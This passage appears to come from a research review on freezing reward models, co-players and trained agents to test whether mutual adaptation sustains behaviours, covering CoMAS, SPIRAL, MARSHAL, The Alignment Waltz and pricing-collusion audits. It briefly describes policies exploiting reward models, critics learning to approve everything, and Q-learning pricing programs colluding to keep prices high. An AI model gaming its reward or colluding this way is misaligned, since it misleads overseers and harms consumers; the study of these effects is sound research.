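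With this protection, updating the reward model added only 1.3 percentage points on the desktop tasks, or about three of the 230 test tasks. It added more on ALFWorld, 4.5 points, or about six of 140 tasks. For coding problems, the reward model writes tests that the policy's programs must pass. On the LiveBench benchmark, joint training raised the share of correct tests from 27.8 to 73.3 per cent, but the policy's coding accuracy rose only from 38.8 to 40.0 per cent.

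### Agents that reward one another

Some groups of agents have no separate reward model. In *CoMAS*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents that take turns in three roles. One agent solves a problem, another looks for flaws in the solution, and a third reads both and gives a score from 1 to 3. A score of 3 gives the solver a reward of 1 and the critic 0, a score of 2 gives each of them 0.5, and a score of 1 gives the solver 0 and the critic 1. The scoring agent gets no reward for its score, but it is penalized if it breaks the required format.

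In experiments with two agents, the researchers then removed parts of this arrangement. Without the critic, agents scored solutions directly. Rewards began near 0.8 and then fell because the agents became stricter judges. Without the separate scoring step, critics approved or rejected solutions themselves and earned more when their verdicts agreed. Rewards climbed towards 1.0 because the agents learned to approve everything. In both cases, the agents did worse on the benchmarks after training than before.

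Both removals changed the rule for assigning rewards while the agents kept learning, so neither was a freeze. The failures show that the original rule mattered, but not whether the scorers had to keep adapting. An experimenter could test that by keeping the three roles and having an untrained copy of the model do all the scoring. In the original arrangement, the scorers earn nothing for good scoring but still change, because each agent uses the same parameters in all three roles.

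The solver's and critic's rewards always add up to 1, so their average across the whole group is 0.5 whatever the agents do. Xue and colleagues take the steady average of about 0.5 in the intact system as a sign of stable training, but the benchmark results are better evidence that training worked.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) has two separately trained models supply each other's labels. Each model answers a problem 12 times, and its most common answer becomes the label for the other. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.4 per cent on seven benchmarks before training and 54.9 per cent after training on its own labels. It averaged 55.8 per cent when a model with 3 billion parameters supplied its labels but received none from it, and 57.4 per cent when the two models taught each other.

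The one-way teacher thus produced 5.4 of the 7.0 points gained with mutual training. The remaining 1.6 points could come from the teacher adapting to its pupil or simply from the teacher improving, since the smaller model's own average rose from 42.1 to 47.8 per cent during mutual training. To find out which, an experimenter could freeze the improved small model and use it to train a fresh copy of the large one.

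Yang and colleagues also analyse a simplified version of this process for a single problem, treating all wrong answers as one. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly. A model that learns from its own labels drifts towards whichever answer it already prefers, so it ends up right if its probability starts above 0.5 and wrong if it starts below. With mutual labels and equal learning rates, the rates of change are

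dp_A/dt = q(p_A) φ(p_B)

dp_B/dt = q(p_B) φ(p_A)

Here q is always positive, and φ has the same sign as p − 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if p_A + p_B starts above 1 and wrong if it starts below 1.

Suppose p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.2. Trained on their own labels, A ends up right and B wrong. With mutual labels, both end up right because the probabilities add up to more than 1. The same equations predict that if B is frozen at 0.2, φ(p_B) stays negative and A's probability of a correct answer falls towards 0. This collapse happens because B can no longer improve, even though its labels are no worse than they were at the start. If A is frozen at 0.9 instead, B learns the correct answer. The effect of a freeze can therefore depend on which model the experimenter freezes and at what stage of its training.

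Models can correct each other only if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that pairs of models from different families agreed on 68.4 per cent of labels at the end of training, compared with 79.8 per cent for pairs from the same family. Across 12 runs, the correlation between lower agreement and larger gains over self-labelling was 0.88.

### Telling a stale scorer from a lost loop

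When a behaviour collapses under a frozen reward model, the experimenter needs a score that the policy isn't trained to maximise. Hong and colleagues used MATH500 accuracy, and Wolf and colleagues used the gold model. If the training reward rises while the independent score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model, but if both fall, exploitation is less likely. The gold model is not fully independent, though, because it also supplied the labels used to train the smaller reward models. They could inherit its errors without this showing up in the results.

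How far the policy has moved also matters. A policy that learns quickly will sooner produce outputs unlike those the frozen scorer was trained on, so comparing two runs after the same number of steps can be unfair. Wolf and colleagues instead grouped their results by how far the policy's output probabilities had moved from their starting values. If a frozen scorer gives worse results than an updated one even when the policies have moved equally far, a difference in learning speed can't explain the gap.

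Retraining the frozen reward model once is a more direct test. Suppose accuracy begins to fall at step 120. The experimenter goes back to the policy saved at step 110, retrains the reward model on that policy's answers, freezes it again and resumes training. If accuracy then holds for many more steps, the old reward model had stopped scoring the policy's current answers well. If accuracy falls just as soon, even though the retrained model ranks the current answers correctly, the behaviour may need a reward model that keeps being updated. A comparison run should retrain the reward model by the same amount on old answers, to check whether any extra training would have helped.

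An experimenter can also replay the reward model's history. In the first run, the policy and the reward model both update, and the experimenter saves the reward model after every step. A second run, with different random numbers, uses the saved versions in the same order. This second run is a yoked control for retraining because its reward model improves on the usual schedule but does not respond to the second policy. If the second policy does as well as the first, an improving reward model was enough. If the second policy finds errors that the saved versions never correct, and its performance collapses, the first policy probably depended on a reward model that adapted to it.

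## Training one agent against fixed co-players

Suppose two pricing programs have learned to charge high prices, and the experimenter freezes program B while program A keeps learning. This removes mutual adaptation, the part of the learning loop that runs through B, but B still reacts to A's prices.

Those reactions can be enough to maintain a behaviour. Tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Suppose both players earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner 0. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, a learner earns 3 every round by always cooperating, 5 and then 1 every round by always defecting, and 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on by alternating. With a discount factor γ, these reward sequences are worth 3/(1 − γ), 5 + γ/(1 − γ) and 5/(1 − γ²). Cooperation is worth most when γ is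 above 2/3, so a patient learner will come to cooperate with a partner that never learns. Similarly, if A's prices stay high after B is frozen, A doesn't need B to keep learning, but B's fixed retaliation may still be keeping them high.

Biologists use the same design with living organisms. In one treatment reported in *Host–Pathogen Coevolution*, a host evolved against a pathogen that the experimenters replaced from frozen stock at every transfer. In another, the pathogen evolved against an unchanging host, and in a third, both evolved together. An experimenter with two AI agents should likewise freeze each in turn.

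Experiments with language models usually keep the co-player fixed from the start of training and compare the result with self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself that improve as it does. They therefore test whether mutual adaptation helps produce a skill, but not whether it maintains the skill afterwards.

### Exploiting a fixed opponent

A learner can do well against a fixed opponent by exploiting a single habit. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A learner that always plays paper wins half its games and loses a quarter. It has learned nothing else about the game, and an opponent that could adapt would soon switch to scissors.

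SPIRAL, a 2025 paper on self-play for language models, suggests that this is why self-play works better. The researchers trained models on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and three-card Kuhn poker. They compared self-play with training against a random player and against two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player collapsed. Training against the fixed models brought some early progress, but performance then levelled off. Self-play produced larger gains across games and reasoning benchmarks.

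The learner won none of its games against Gemini at training step 16, 37.5 per cent at step 128 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. All three figures are multiples of an eighth, so they may come from very few games. In self-play, the model won 52.3, 51.7 and 50.9 per cent of its games at the same steps against its version from 16 steps earlier. The developers interpret the rising win rate as exploitation and the steady one as continued learning. However, any learner that improves at a game will win more often against a fixed opponent, and a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against its recent self. The smaller gains on other tasks are better evidence of exploitation.

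A collapse can also have a cause unrelated to the opponent. SPIRAL normally compares each reward with the average for the same role, such as first or second player. In self-play without this step, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

### Expert opponents

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on one game at a time, by self-play or against a fixed expert. In noughts and crosses, the expert was a search program that simulated 100 continuations before each move. In Kuhn poker, it played a Nash equilibrium strategy, which keeps the most an opponent can win on average as low as possible. *MARSHAL* then tested the agents on both games and on four others, including two versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints.

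| Test game | Trained on noughts and crosses: self-play | Trained on noughts and crosses: fixed expert | Trained on Kuhn poker: self-play | Trained on Kuhn poker: fixed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 53.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 38.8 | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 22.8 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Leduc Hold'em (a larger poker game) | 43.0 | 41.5 | 63.0 | 0 |
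| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

(A score of 100 is the theoretical best and 0 is the worst result observed. For competitive games, the figures average the scores for moving first and second.)

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents trained against a fixed expert overfit to it, but their results for noughts and crosses are mixed. The agent trained on that game against a fixed expert did better at it and at Kuhn poker, which it had never played, about equally well at Leduc Hold'em, and worse at the other three games. Its lead at noughts and crosses may come partly from the test, because one of the two test opponents was the search program it had trained against.

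The agent trained on Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored 0 in every other game, whether it moved first or second. Such complete failure may have a cause other than poor strategy. For example, the agent might have stopped producing legal moves in unfamiliar games. Counting its illegal moves would show whether this happened.

A learner also gets less information from playing the equilibrium opponent than from playing an ordinary one. A first player with the lowest card loses one chip on average against the equilibrium opponent, whether that player always bluffs or never bluffs, so the rewards don't show how often to bluff. In self-play, bluffing improves the average result only while the other side folds too often. Bluffing would also improve the result against a fixed opponent that folded too often, so the rewards are uninformative because of this opponent's particular strategy as well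 as its failure to adapt.

Another of the researchers' tests suggests caution in attributing a drop on an unseen game to the loss of mutual adaptation. They trained an agent on noughts and crosses by self-play, which kept mutual adaptation intact, but gave it one score for the whole game instead of crediting each turn separately. It scored 34.8 on Mini Hanabi, almost the same as the 34.9 for the agent trained with the fixed expert.

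### A frozen partner in a cooperative task

Freezing a cooperative partner raises a different problem. In *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a conversation agent answers a user's request, and a feedback agent can suggest a revision if the answer is unsafe or refuses something harmless. Both agents start from the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The conversation agent receives a reward of 1 for an answer with neither fault and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is the change in that score after the revision, so useful feedback is rewarded with 1 and harmful feedback with −1. It receives this part only if it labelled the original answer correctly.

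Only the feedback agent learns in the first stage of training, and both agents learn in the second. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues kept the conversation agent frozen through both stages. The table also includes other versions they tested. The last column combines the two failure rates into one score, the harmonic mean of the percentages of attacks resisted and harmless requests answered.

| Conversation agent | Feedback agent | Attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Combined score |
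|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 26.5 | 25.7 | 73.9 |
| Trained alone | None | 12.2 | 8.6 | 89.6 |
| Untrained | Untrained | 13.4 | 12.7 | 86.9 |
| Frozen | Trained | 5.1 | 14.2 | 90.1 |
| Trained | Trained | 3.7 | 7.6 | 94.3 |

The researchers attribute the gain from 90.1 to 94.3 to the agents evolving together. But the 94.3 comes from two trained agents and the 90.1 from one, and training the conversation agent alone raised its score from 73.9 to 89.6. A fairer comparison would train the conversation agent alone, train the feedback agent with a frozen partner, and then pair them. If this pair also scored about 94, the gain would come from having two trained agents, whether or not they had adapted to each other.

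Training the feedback agent alone produced about half of the second stage's improvement. After the first stage, 11.7 per cent of attacks from one test set succeeded, and the agents refused 35.1 per cent of harmless requests from another. Training only the feedback agent further, with the conversation agent frozen, reduced these rates to 8.1 and 22.4 per cent. Training both agents reduced them to 4.6 and 9.9 per cent.

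When both agents adapt, the feedback agent can have trouble learning to recognize bad answers, because the conversation agent gives fewer of them as it improves. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin with a frozen conversation agent.

### Other differences between self-play and fixed opponents

All three experiments changed several things along with mutual adaptation:

| What changed | SPIRAL | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
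|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player's strength | Gemini won every early game; the random player was very weak | Expert from the first game | Stayed at its untrained level instead of improving |
| Variety | One opponent instead of many versions of the learner | One search program or one poker strategy | One unchanging way of answering and revising |
| Rise in difficulty | None | None | Bad answers stayed common instead of becoming rarer |
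| Learning | From one side of each game instead of both | From one side of each game instead of both | One agent received updates instead of two |
| Fixed habits to exploit | Possible with both language models | Possible with the search program; equilibrium play has no profitable weakness | Wording that works only on the frozen partner |

For the learning row, self-play usually has only one learner, because one set of parameters controls every player, but that learner can learn from every player's moves. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026), which uses a four-player card game, the learner collected examples from all four seats in self-play but from only one seat when it trained against fixed opponents. Both versions played 64 games per training batch, so self-play supplied roughly four times as many examples.

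Patwa trained agents against three kinds of opponents: current copies of the learner, earlier versions saved during the same run, and a rule-based player called Smart. With the better of two learning methods, agents trained against current copies won 43.5 per cent of their test games against Smart, those trained against earlier versions won 40.6 per cent, and those trained only against Smart won 37.8 per cent. Training against Smart may have helped least because its fixed rules kept leading to similar positions. But each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 games, and the 2.9-point gap between current copies and earlier versions is only about 1.3 times the standard error from the test games alone. With the other learning method, agents trained against earlier versions did worst, so a varied set of opponents was not enough to help.

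The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) attributes the speed of self-play to a gradual increase in difficulty. A program that plays itself starts against a beginner and faces harder opponents as it improves, so it learns in small steps from easy examples to hard ones. This explanation does not rely on mutual adaptation. The programs in the SPIRAL and MARSHAL comparisons that faced a fixed opponent throughout lacked both this progression and an opponent that could respond.

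The same ambiguity affects systems in which one model sets tasks for another. In *Search Self-play* (2025), training the question-writing and answering models together worked better than training either one alone. The answering model's success rate dipped during joint training, and the paper treats this as crucial evidence that the question writer had adapted. But harder questions from a list prepared in advance would cause the same dip.

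*Skill Self-Play* (2026) reports that freezing the task-writing model at its starting version lowered the overall benchmark score by 2.1 points. When the solver that judged task difficulty was also frozen, the drop grew to 3.2 points. Neither frozen model had been trained for its role, so the drop may come from poor tasks and poor judgements. Freezing copies taken after joint training would show how much of the drop remains when both models are competent.

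### Opponents recorded in another run

An experimenter can replay an opponent's learning history, as with a reward model's history, to distinguish the effect of an opponent that changes over time from the effect of one that adapts to the learner. Two separate learners, A and B, train together while the experimenter saves B's policy after every update. A fresh copy of A then plays the saved versions in their original order, for the same number of games each. Each saved version still reacts to A's moves within a game, but the sequence of versions does not depend on what the new A learns.

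The comparison run should have a fresh A and a live B that learn together, with the same amount of data for A. Keeping A and B as separate models also ensures that A learns from only its own side in every condition. Suppose A then scores as follows in games against new opponents:

| A's opponent during training | A's score |
|---|---|
| B's final version throughout | 48 |
| B's saved versions in random order | 52 |
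| B's saved versions in original order | 57 |
| Live B | 60 |

Of the 12-point gap between the first and last rows, only 3 points depend on B's responding to the new A. Another 5 come from the order of the opponents, and the remaining 4 from meeting several versions, some of them weaker. Self-play experiments usually report something like these two rows and credit the whole gap to mutual adaptation. The experimenter would need to repeat the comparison with many recorded runs, because one recording might contain an unusually good or bad series of opponents.

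Many self-play systems already use saved opponents, but these usually still depend on the learner in some way. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses among frozen opponents according to the learner's win rate x against each one. One version gives each opponent a weight of x(1 − x), so an opponent the learner beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90 per cent of the time gets 0.09. The learner's progress therefore changes which opponents it meets. Patwa's saved opponents also depended on the learner, because they came from its own run.

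*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) is closer to the recorded control. It trained an attacker against saved versions of KataGo, a strong Go program, starting with an early version that played without search and ending with the latest version searching 1,024 positions per move. These versions came from KataGo's own earlier training and did not adapt to the attacker. The aim, however, was to build up to a strong fixed target, not to compare recorded opponents with live ones.

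A recorded series of opponents can get out of step with the new learner. If A learns more slowly the second time, it will face opponents that are too strong, and its score may fall only because they advanced too quickly. One remedy is to move to the next saved version of the opponents only when A does as well as the original A did at that point. A then influences the pace but not what the opponents have learned.

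Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2020), in *Trying AGAIN instead of Trying Longer*, tested both kinds of pacing with recorded tasks instead of opponents. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk over obstacles while a teaching program chose courses on which the robot's performance was changing fastest. The researchers recorded these choices and used them to train a new robot. With the original timetable, the new robot mastered 43.5 per cent of test courses on average, compared with 38.6 per cent for robots with the live teacher. Waiting to move on until the new robot matched the first one's rewards also gave 43.5 per cent, and ignoring the order gave 44.3 per cent.

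The live teacher therefore didn't need to respond to the robot in that experiment, and the tasks didn't need to follow a particular order. But the recording had an advantage because Portelas and colleagues first removed the parts in which the original robot had made little progress. An obstacle course also can't exploit a robot's weaknesses as an opponent can. With a short-legged robot, more than half of the first runs failed completely and left poor recordings. In that case, combining the recording with a live teacher worked better when the pace depended on the new robot's rewards.

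No study of language-model agents appears to have used a recorded series of opponents as a control for mutual adaptation. The closest experiment is in an artificial-life paper, *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), which studied small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Host programs earn resources by computing logic functions. A parasite program can infect a host if the two compute at least one function in common, and it takes 80 per cent of the host's processing time. Hosts can escape by switching to a function the parasites don't compute.

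The researchers compared 50 host populations that evolved with live parasites and 50 that evolved without any. They measured a host's complexity by the number of basic logic operations its most complex function required. The most complex function of all evolved in 17 populations with live parasites and in none without them. In a frozen condition, hosts faced a fixed mix of parasites taken from halfway through an earlier run. In a replay condition, the mix changed every 1,000 time units as it had in the earlier run, regardless of what the new hosts did. In both conditions, hosts became more complex than those without parasites but less complex than those with live ones.

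The shortfall in host complexity under replay is evidence that the parasites' responses mattered, but replayed parasites also died out in more populations than live ones did (30 compared with 12). Removing live parasites halfway through a run had also made hosts less complex, so some of the shortfall probably came from having no parasites. Extinction explains much less of the result with frozen parasites, which died out in only 3 of 49 populations and still produced less complex hosts than live parasites did.

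A recorded language-model opponent can't die out, but the learner may start winning every game against it. Its rewards would then be constant, so under GRPO it would stop improving. An experimenter could easily mistake this for an effect of removing mutual adaptation, and should therefore track the win rate throughout the recorded run and compare the learners before either starts winning every game.

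## Freezing every agent after training

If a collective behaviour continues after an experimenter freezes every agent, ongoing learning is not maintaining it. The interaction loop may be maintaining it, or each agent may be doing the same thing whatever the others do. To tell which, the experimenter needs to disturb the system or cut the interaction loop as well.

### Clusters that form without learning

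Zhang and Zhao trained their foragers for 200 episodes, froze every table and scattered the agents at random around the ring. Each agent then made about 800 more decisions. Because the agents started from a new scatter, any clusters had to form under the frozen policies.

The clustering index is the variance of the number of cooperators per patch divided by the mean. The mean is 7, since 448 cooperators share 64 patches. If each cooperator landed on a random patch, the variance would also be about 7 and the index about 1. If half the patches held 14 cooperators each and the rest held none, the variance would be 49 and the index 7. Crowding the cooperators evenly into a quarter of the patches would give an index of 21.

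Cooperators that had trained among randomly moving defectors averaged an index of 24.7 over ten training runs, about what they would reach by sharing 14 patches equally. When both types had trained at the same learning rate, the index was 7.9.

Cooperators with a learning rate of zero from the start move at random and have an index of 0.94. The frozen cooperators, whose index is 24.7, also have a learning rate of zero during the measurement, so the difference comes from what their tables contain. An experimenter who used untrained agents as the "learning off" condition would wrongly conclude that the clusters vanish when learning stops. Together, the two conditions show that these foragers have to learn before they can cluster, but can keep clustering after learning stops.

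Frozen agents build clusters through the interaction loop. Zhang and Zhao recorded the frozen cooperators' behaviour and condensed it into a simple rule. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, a cooperator moved towards that neighbour 71 per cent of the time and away from it 8 per cent of the time. A cooperator adds more resource to a patch than it consumes, so each arrival makes the patch more attractive to the next. To cut this loop, the researchers made moves towards and away from the richer neighbour equally likely, without changing the chance of staying put. The index fell from 27.3 under the simple rule to 1.0, and no marked clusters formed in any of 50 test runs. The loop also works without learning, since cooperators that followed hand-written rules for seeking richer patches reached an index of 40 to 51.

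The clusters persist even though they reduce the group's total welfare. Total welfare was 1,759 with the cooperators that reached 24.7, compared with 2,199 under random movement, because the agents lost far more to crowding than they gained from the resource. Each agent had learned from its own payoff, which does not include the crowding it imposes on others. When both types learned and the researchers penalized every agent for that crowding during training, the index under frozen policies was 1.06 instead of 7.9.

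### Swapping frozen partners

Training both types produced weaker clusters, possibly because learned defectors break up clusters as they move, or because their presence during training changed what the cooperators learned. Zhang and Zhao separated these explanations by combining frozen tables from different training runs. The learned defectors always came from the runs in which both types had learned.

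| | Beside random defectors | Beside learned defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators trained with random defectors | 24.7 | 45.6 |
| Cooperators trained with learning defectors | 11.0 | 7.9 |

When placed with the same random defectors, the two groups of cooperators scored 24.7 and 11.0, so training with different partners had given them different policies. The learned defectors weakened the clusters formed by cooperators from their own runs but strengthened the clusters formed by the other group. Both effects appeared in all ten runs, although the size of the second varied widely.

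The drop from 24.7 to 7.9 cannot be divided between the two populations, because each one's share depends on which the experimenter swaps first. Swapping the cooperators first lowers the value by 13.7, and then swapping the defectors lowers it by another 3.1. In the opposite order, swapping the defectors raises the value by 20.9, and then swapping the cooperators lowers it by 37.7.

The score of 45.6 also comes from pairing two populations that had not trained together. These cooperators had trained only with defectors that moved at random, and these defectors had trained only with cooperators that were adapting to them. Each population may have met situations that were rare in its training, where its table was less reliable. The result shows how the two frozen policies interact, but no training run would have produced this group.

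### Travelling bands

When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, clusters of cooperators moved steadily round the ring as bands. Zhang and Zhao studied two pairs of learning rates with this ratio, and bands travelled in all ten training runs with each pair. Some bands went left and others right, and nothing in the environment distinguishes the two directions. But in runs with travelling bands, an average of 96 per cent of cooperators moved more often with the band than against it.

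The researchers tested whether the bands depend on this shared preference by removing it from the frozen policies. Half the time, each agent looked up the mirror image of its observation in its policy and took the mirror image of the action listed. An agent that had always moved right when its two neighbouring patches looked alike would now move left as often as right, while an agent that moved towards the richer patch on either side would still do so.

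Mirroring changed about a third of the agents' actions and made them less predictable. Randomness alone might stop a band, so a control kept the original tables but had the agents choose at random about half the time. A random choice among three actions differs from the original two thirds of the time, so this also changed about a third of the actions.

| Frozen policies | Bands travel, first pair of rates | Clustering, first pair | Bands travel, second pair of rates | Clustering, second pair |
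|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49 of 50 | 14.8 | 50 of 50 | 22.6 |
| Directional preference removed | 0 of 50 | 7.3 | 2 of 50 | 20.9 |
| Matched randomness | 4 of 50 | 3.0 | 4 of 50 | 2.5 |
| Random choice 30 per cent of the time | 40 of 50 | 5.7 | 44 of 50 | 7.2 |

(The first pair is 0.2 for cooperators and 0.05 for defectors, and the second is 0.05 and 0.0125.)

The matched control also stopped most of the bands, so counting travelling bands cannot distinguish the two explanations, but the clustering scores can. Randomness broke up the clusters before it stopped the bands, whereas removing the directional preference at the second pair of rates stopped the bands and left the clusters almost intact. This is good evidence that the bands depend on the preference. The evidence at the first pair is weaker because mirroring also halved the clustering. In addition, the control matched only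 the average number of changed actions, and changes may matter more in some situations than in others.

### The choice of checkpoint

Freezing captures the policies at one point in training, and more training can change them. Zhang and Zhao froze copies of the policies after 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 episodes of training with learning rates of 0.141 for cooperators and 0.05 for defectors. Bands travelled in 0, 4, 10, 8 and 1 of the ten runs, respectively. With learning rates of 0.025 for cooperators and 0.0125 for defectors, the counts were 0, 0, 2, 9 and 9.

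At 200 episodes, travelling bands were present in every run of the first group and almost none in the second. The first group's bands persisted when the agents stopped learning but disappeared when they kept learning. A behaviour that survives a freeze may therefore still disappear if the agents continue to learn.

The weaker clustering after joint training may also be temporary. Zhang and Zhao extended three runs with equal learning rates and three in which only cooperators learned. Between episodes 1,400 and 1,600, the average index was 20.3 in the first group and 24.9 in the second, so most of the original gap had closed. Repeating the swaps at that stage might produce a quite different two-by-two table.

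### Prices that recover from a forced cut

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment with frozen pricing programs. Two Q-learning programs chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program based its choice on both firms' last prices, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states. Training stopped once neither program's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, which usually took at least several hundred thousand periods. At the settings the researchers examined most closely, the programs' profits were about 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

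Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices climbed back over the next few periods. The researchers interpreted this as a reward-and-punishment scheme, in which the threat of a price war keeps prices high.

Calvano and colleagues had other evidence for this reading. Programs that gave less weight to future profits, and so had less to lose from a price war, earned much less. With a discount factor of 0.35 instead of 0.95, the profit gain was only 16 per cent. Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not detect a price cut, also priced close to the competitive level. But neither change isolates the effect of the threat of a price war. Profits rose slightly when the discount factor fell further, and Calvano and colleagues suspected that the discount factor also alters the effective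 speed of learning.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replicated the original finding with 1,024 pairs of programs, each trained for 2 million periods and then frozen with exploration switched off. Their collusion index, which is 0 at the competitive price of 1.473 and 1 at the monopoly price of 1.925, averaged 0.669, or a price of about 1.78. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs. Both prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006 pairs, after 4.7 periods on average.

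The two researchers then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. A rival that was enforcing high prices would have no obvious reason to punish this. But in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and then both prices returned as before. (Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same response to forced rises.)

### Why the prices return

With learning and exploration off, each program always charges the same price after the same two last prices, so each state has exactly one successor. Since there are only 225 states, the pair must eventually revisit one, and from then on it repeats the same price or cycle of prices, called an attractor. Of the 1,024 pairs, 914 had only one attractor, which every state led to, so they would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

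To see how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and applied the same forced cut.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of attractors | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of states leading to the largest attractor | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Trials in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average number of periods to return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

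Prices returned in 70 per cent of trials even with random tables, which contain no strategy, so the return by itself is weak evidence of punishment. With training, prices returned faster and more reliably, and the attractor was more often at a high price.

A single attractor is not evidence against punishment either. Suppose two programs each charge either a high or a low price. Each earns 3 when both charge the high price and 1 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Both programs charge the high price if their prices were equal last time, and the low price otherwise.

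| Last prices | Next prices |
|---|---|
| High, high | High, high |
| High, low | Low, low |
| Low, high | Low, low |
| Low, low | High, high |

Under this rule, which game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift, every state leads back to two high prices, so there is one attractor. The rule also reacts to any mismatch, regardless of who caused it. Yet here it deters undercutting completely. A program that undercuts earns 4 and then 1, when it could have earned 3 and 3. With a discount factor of 0.95, the cut gains 1 and loses 1.9, and no longer series of cuts does better. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that a punishment rule may react to any departure from the usual prices. Because of the forced rise and the single attractor, the drop-and-return pattern doesn't reveal whether a rule deters undercutting. An argument against deterrence has to show that undercutting would be profitable.

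The researchers also checked whether a table with 225 states can hold a punishment rule by building two such programs by hand. One charged the competitive price whenever its rival's last price was below a threshold, and returned to the high price when the rival did. The other also charged the competitive price whenever its own last price was competitive, so it never returned. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first punished for exactly five periods and the second punished forever. The trained programs could therefore have learned a clear punishment rule, but their tables looked like noise away from the usual prices.

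### Whether undercutting pays

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first calculated the profit from a single price cut, after which the program returns to its frozen policy. The cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average it brought in 0.035 immediately and cost 0.208 later, so the rival's response is enough to deter this kind of deviation.

They then calculated the best deviation of any kind. When program B is frozen, its table fixes its response in each of the 225 states. Program A's problem is then small enough to solve with dynamic programming, which finds the price in each state that leads to the highest discounted profit. On average, the best plan earned 17.5 per cent more than A's existing policy. At least one program could gain by deviating in all but one of the 1,024 pairs.

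A longer plan can be profitable when a single cut is not, because the program doesn't have to return to its old policy after the cut. Suppose it normally earns 3 per period, and a cut earns 4 followed by 1 and 1, for a total of 6 instead of 9. The rival's table might respond to some unusual pair of prices by going straight back to a high price. A plan that used this response could produce that pair after each cut and earn 4 and 3 alternately.

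This conflicts with the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions each program played a best response to the other at the prices they normally charged, and that the average loss from failing to do so was only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier calculation considered one change of price at a time, with the program's own policy unchanged afterwards. The 2020 paper leaves some doubt about this. Its reference to best responses suggests a full search, but its reference to solving linear equations fits the narrower check better, because a full search involves choosing the maximum at every step.

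Differences in training might also contribute. The main audit stopped training after a fixed number of periods and reset the prices every 10,000. When the two researchers retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule and no resets, the best deviation still gained 10.4 per cent on average. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often programs trained this way reach a true best response.

Denicolò and Calvano distinguish genuine collusion, in which programs keep prices high because a cut would bring retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which they miss a chance to earn more. *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) reaffirms that programs exploring at random learn the genuine kind. The audit suggests a mixture of the two, because the programs' responses make the simplest price cut unprofitable, but neither program has found the larger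 gains that remain.

How much those missed gains matter depends on who might find them. The best plan requires complete knowledge of the rival's table, which a real competitor would not have. A firm that tried one price cut, saw its profits fall and gave up would experience the rival's response as punishment, even if the rival's table had no coherent rule. But a competition authority that assumed a stable cartel would be wrong about how prices would respond to a more capable entrant.

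### Pairing programs that never met

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired frozen programs from different training runs. Over 2,000 random pairings, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53. The index was similar, at 0.138, when the programs came from pairs with the same usual price, so differences in price alone do not explain the drop. The high price depends on the specific combination of the two programs' tables.

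This does not rule out punishment, because two programs could each have learned to punish but respond differently to the same prices. They might then start a price war that neither had learned to end. The new pairing also takes each program into states it seldom visited late in training. Its entries for those states may still hold their initial values or reflect a few early trials against a rival that has since changed. Re-pairing therefore tests whether a program's policy works against programs it did not train with, and a policy can fail that test even if it was an effective threat to its original partner.

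The same problem affects another of the audit's tests, in which trained programs faced a scripted rival that cooperated until someone undercut it and then punished forever. 77 per cent of the programs undercut it within four periods. This shows that their stored policies do not recognise an unfamiliar punisher. It is little evidence of whether they would have learned to cooperate with one, because they were frozen and could not learn.

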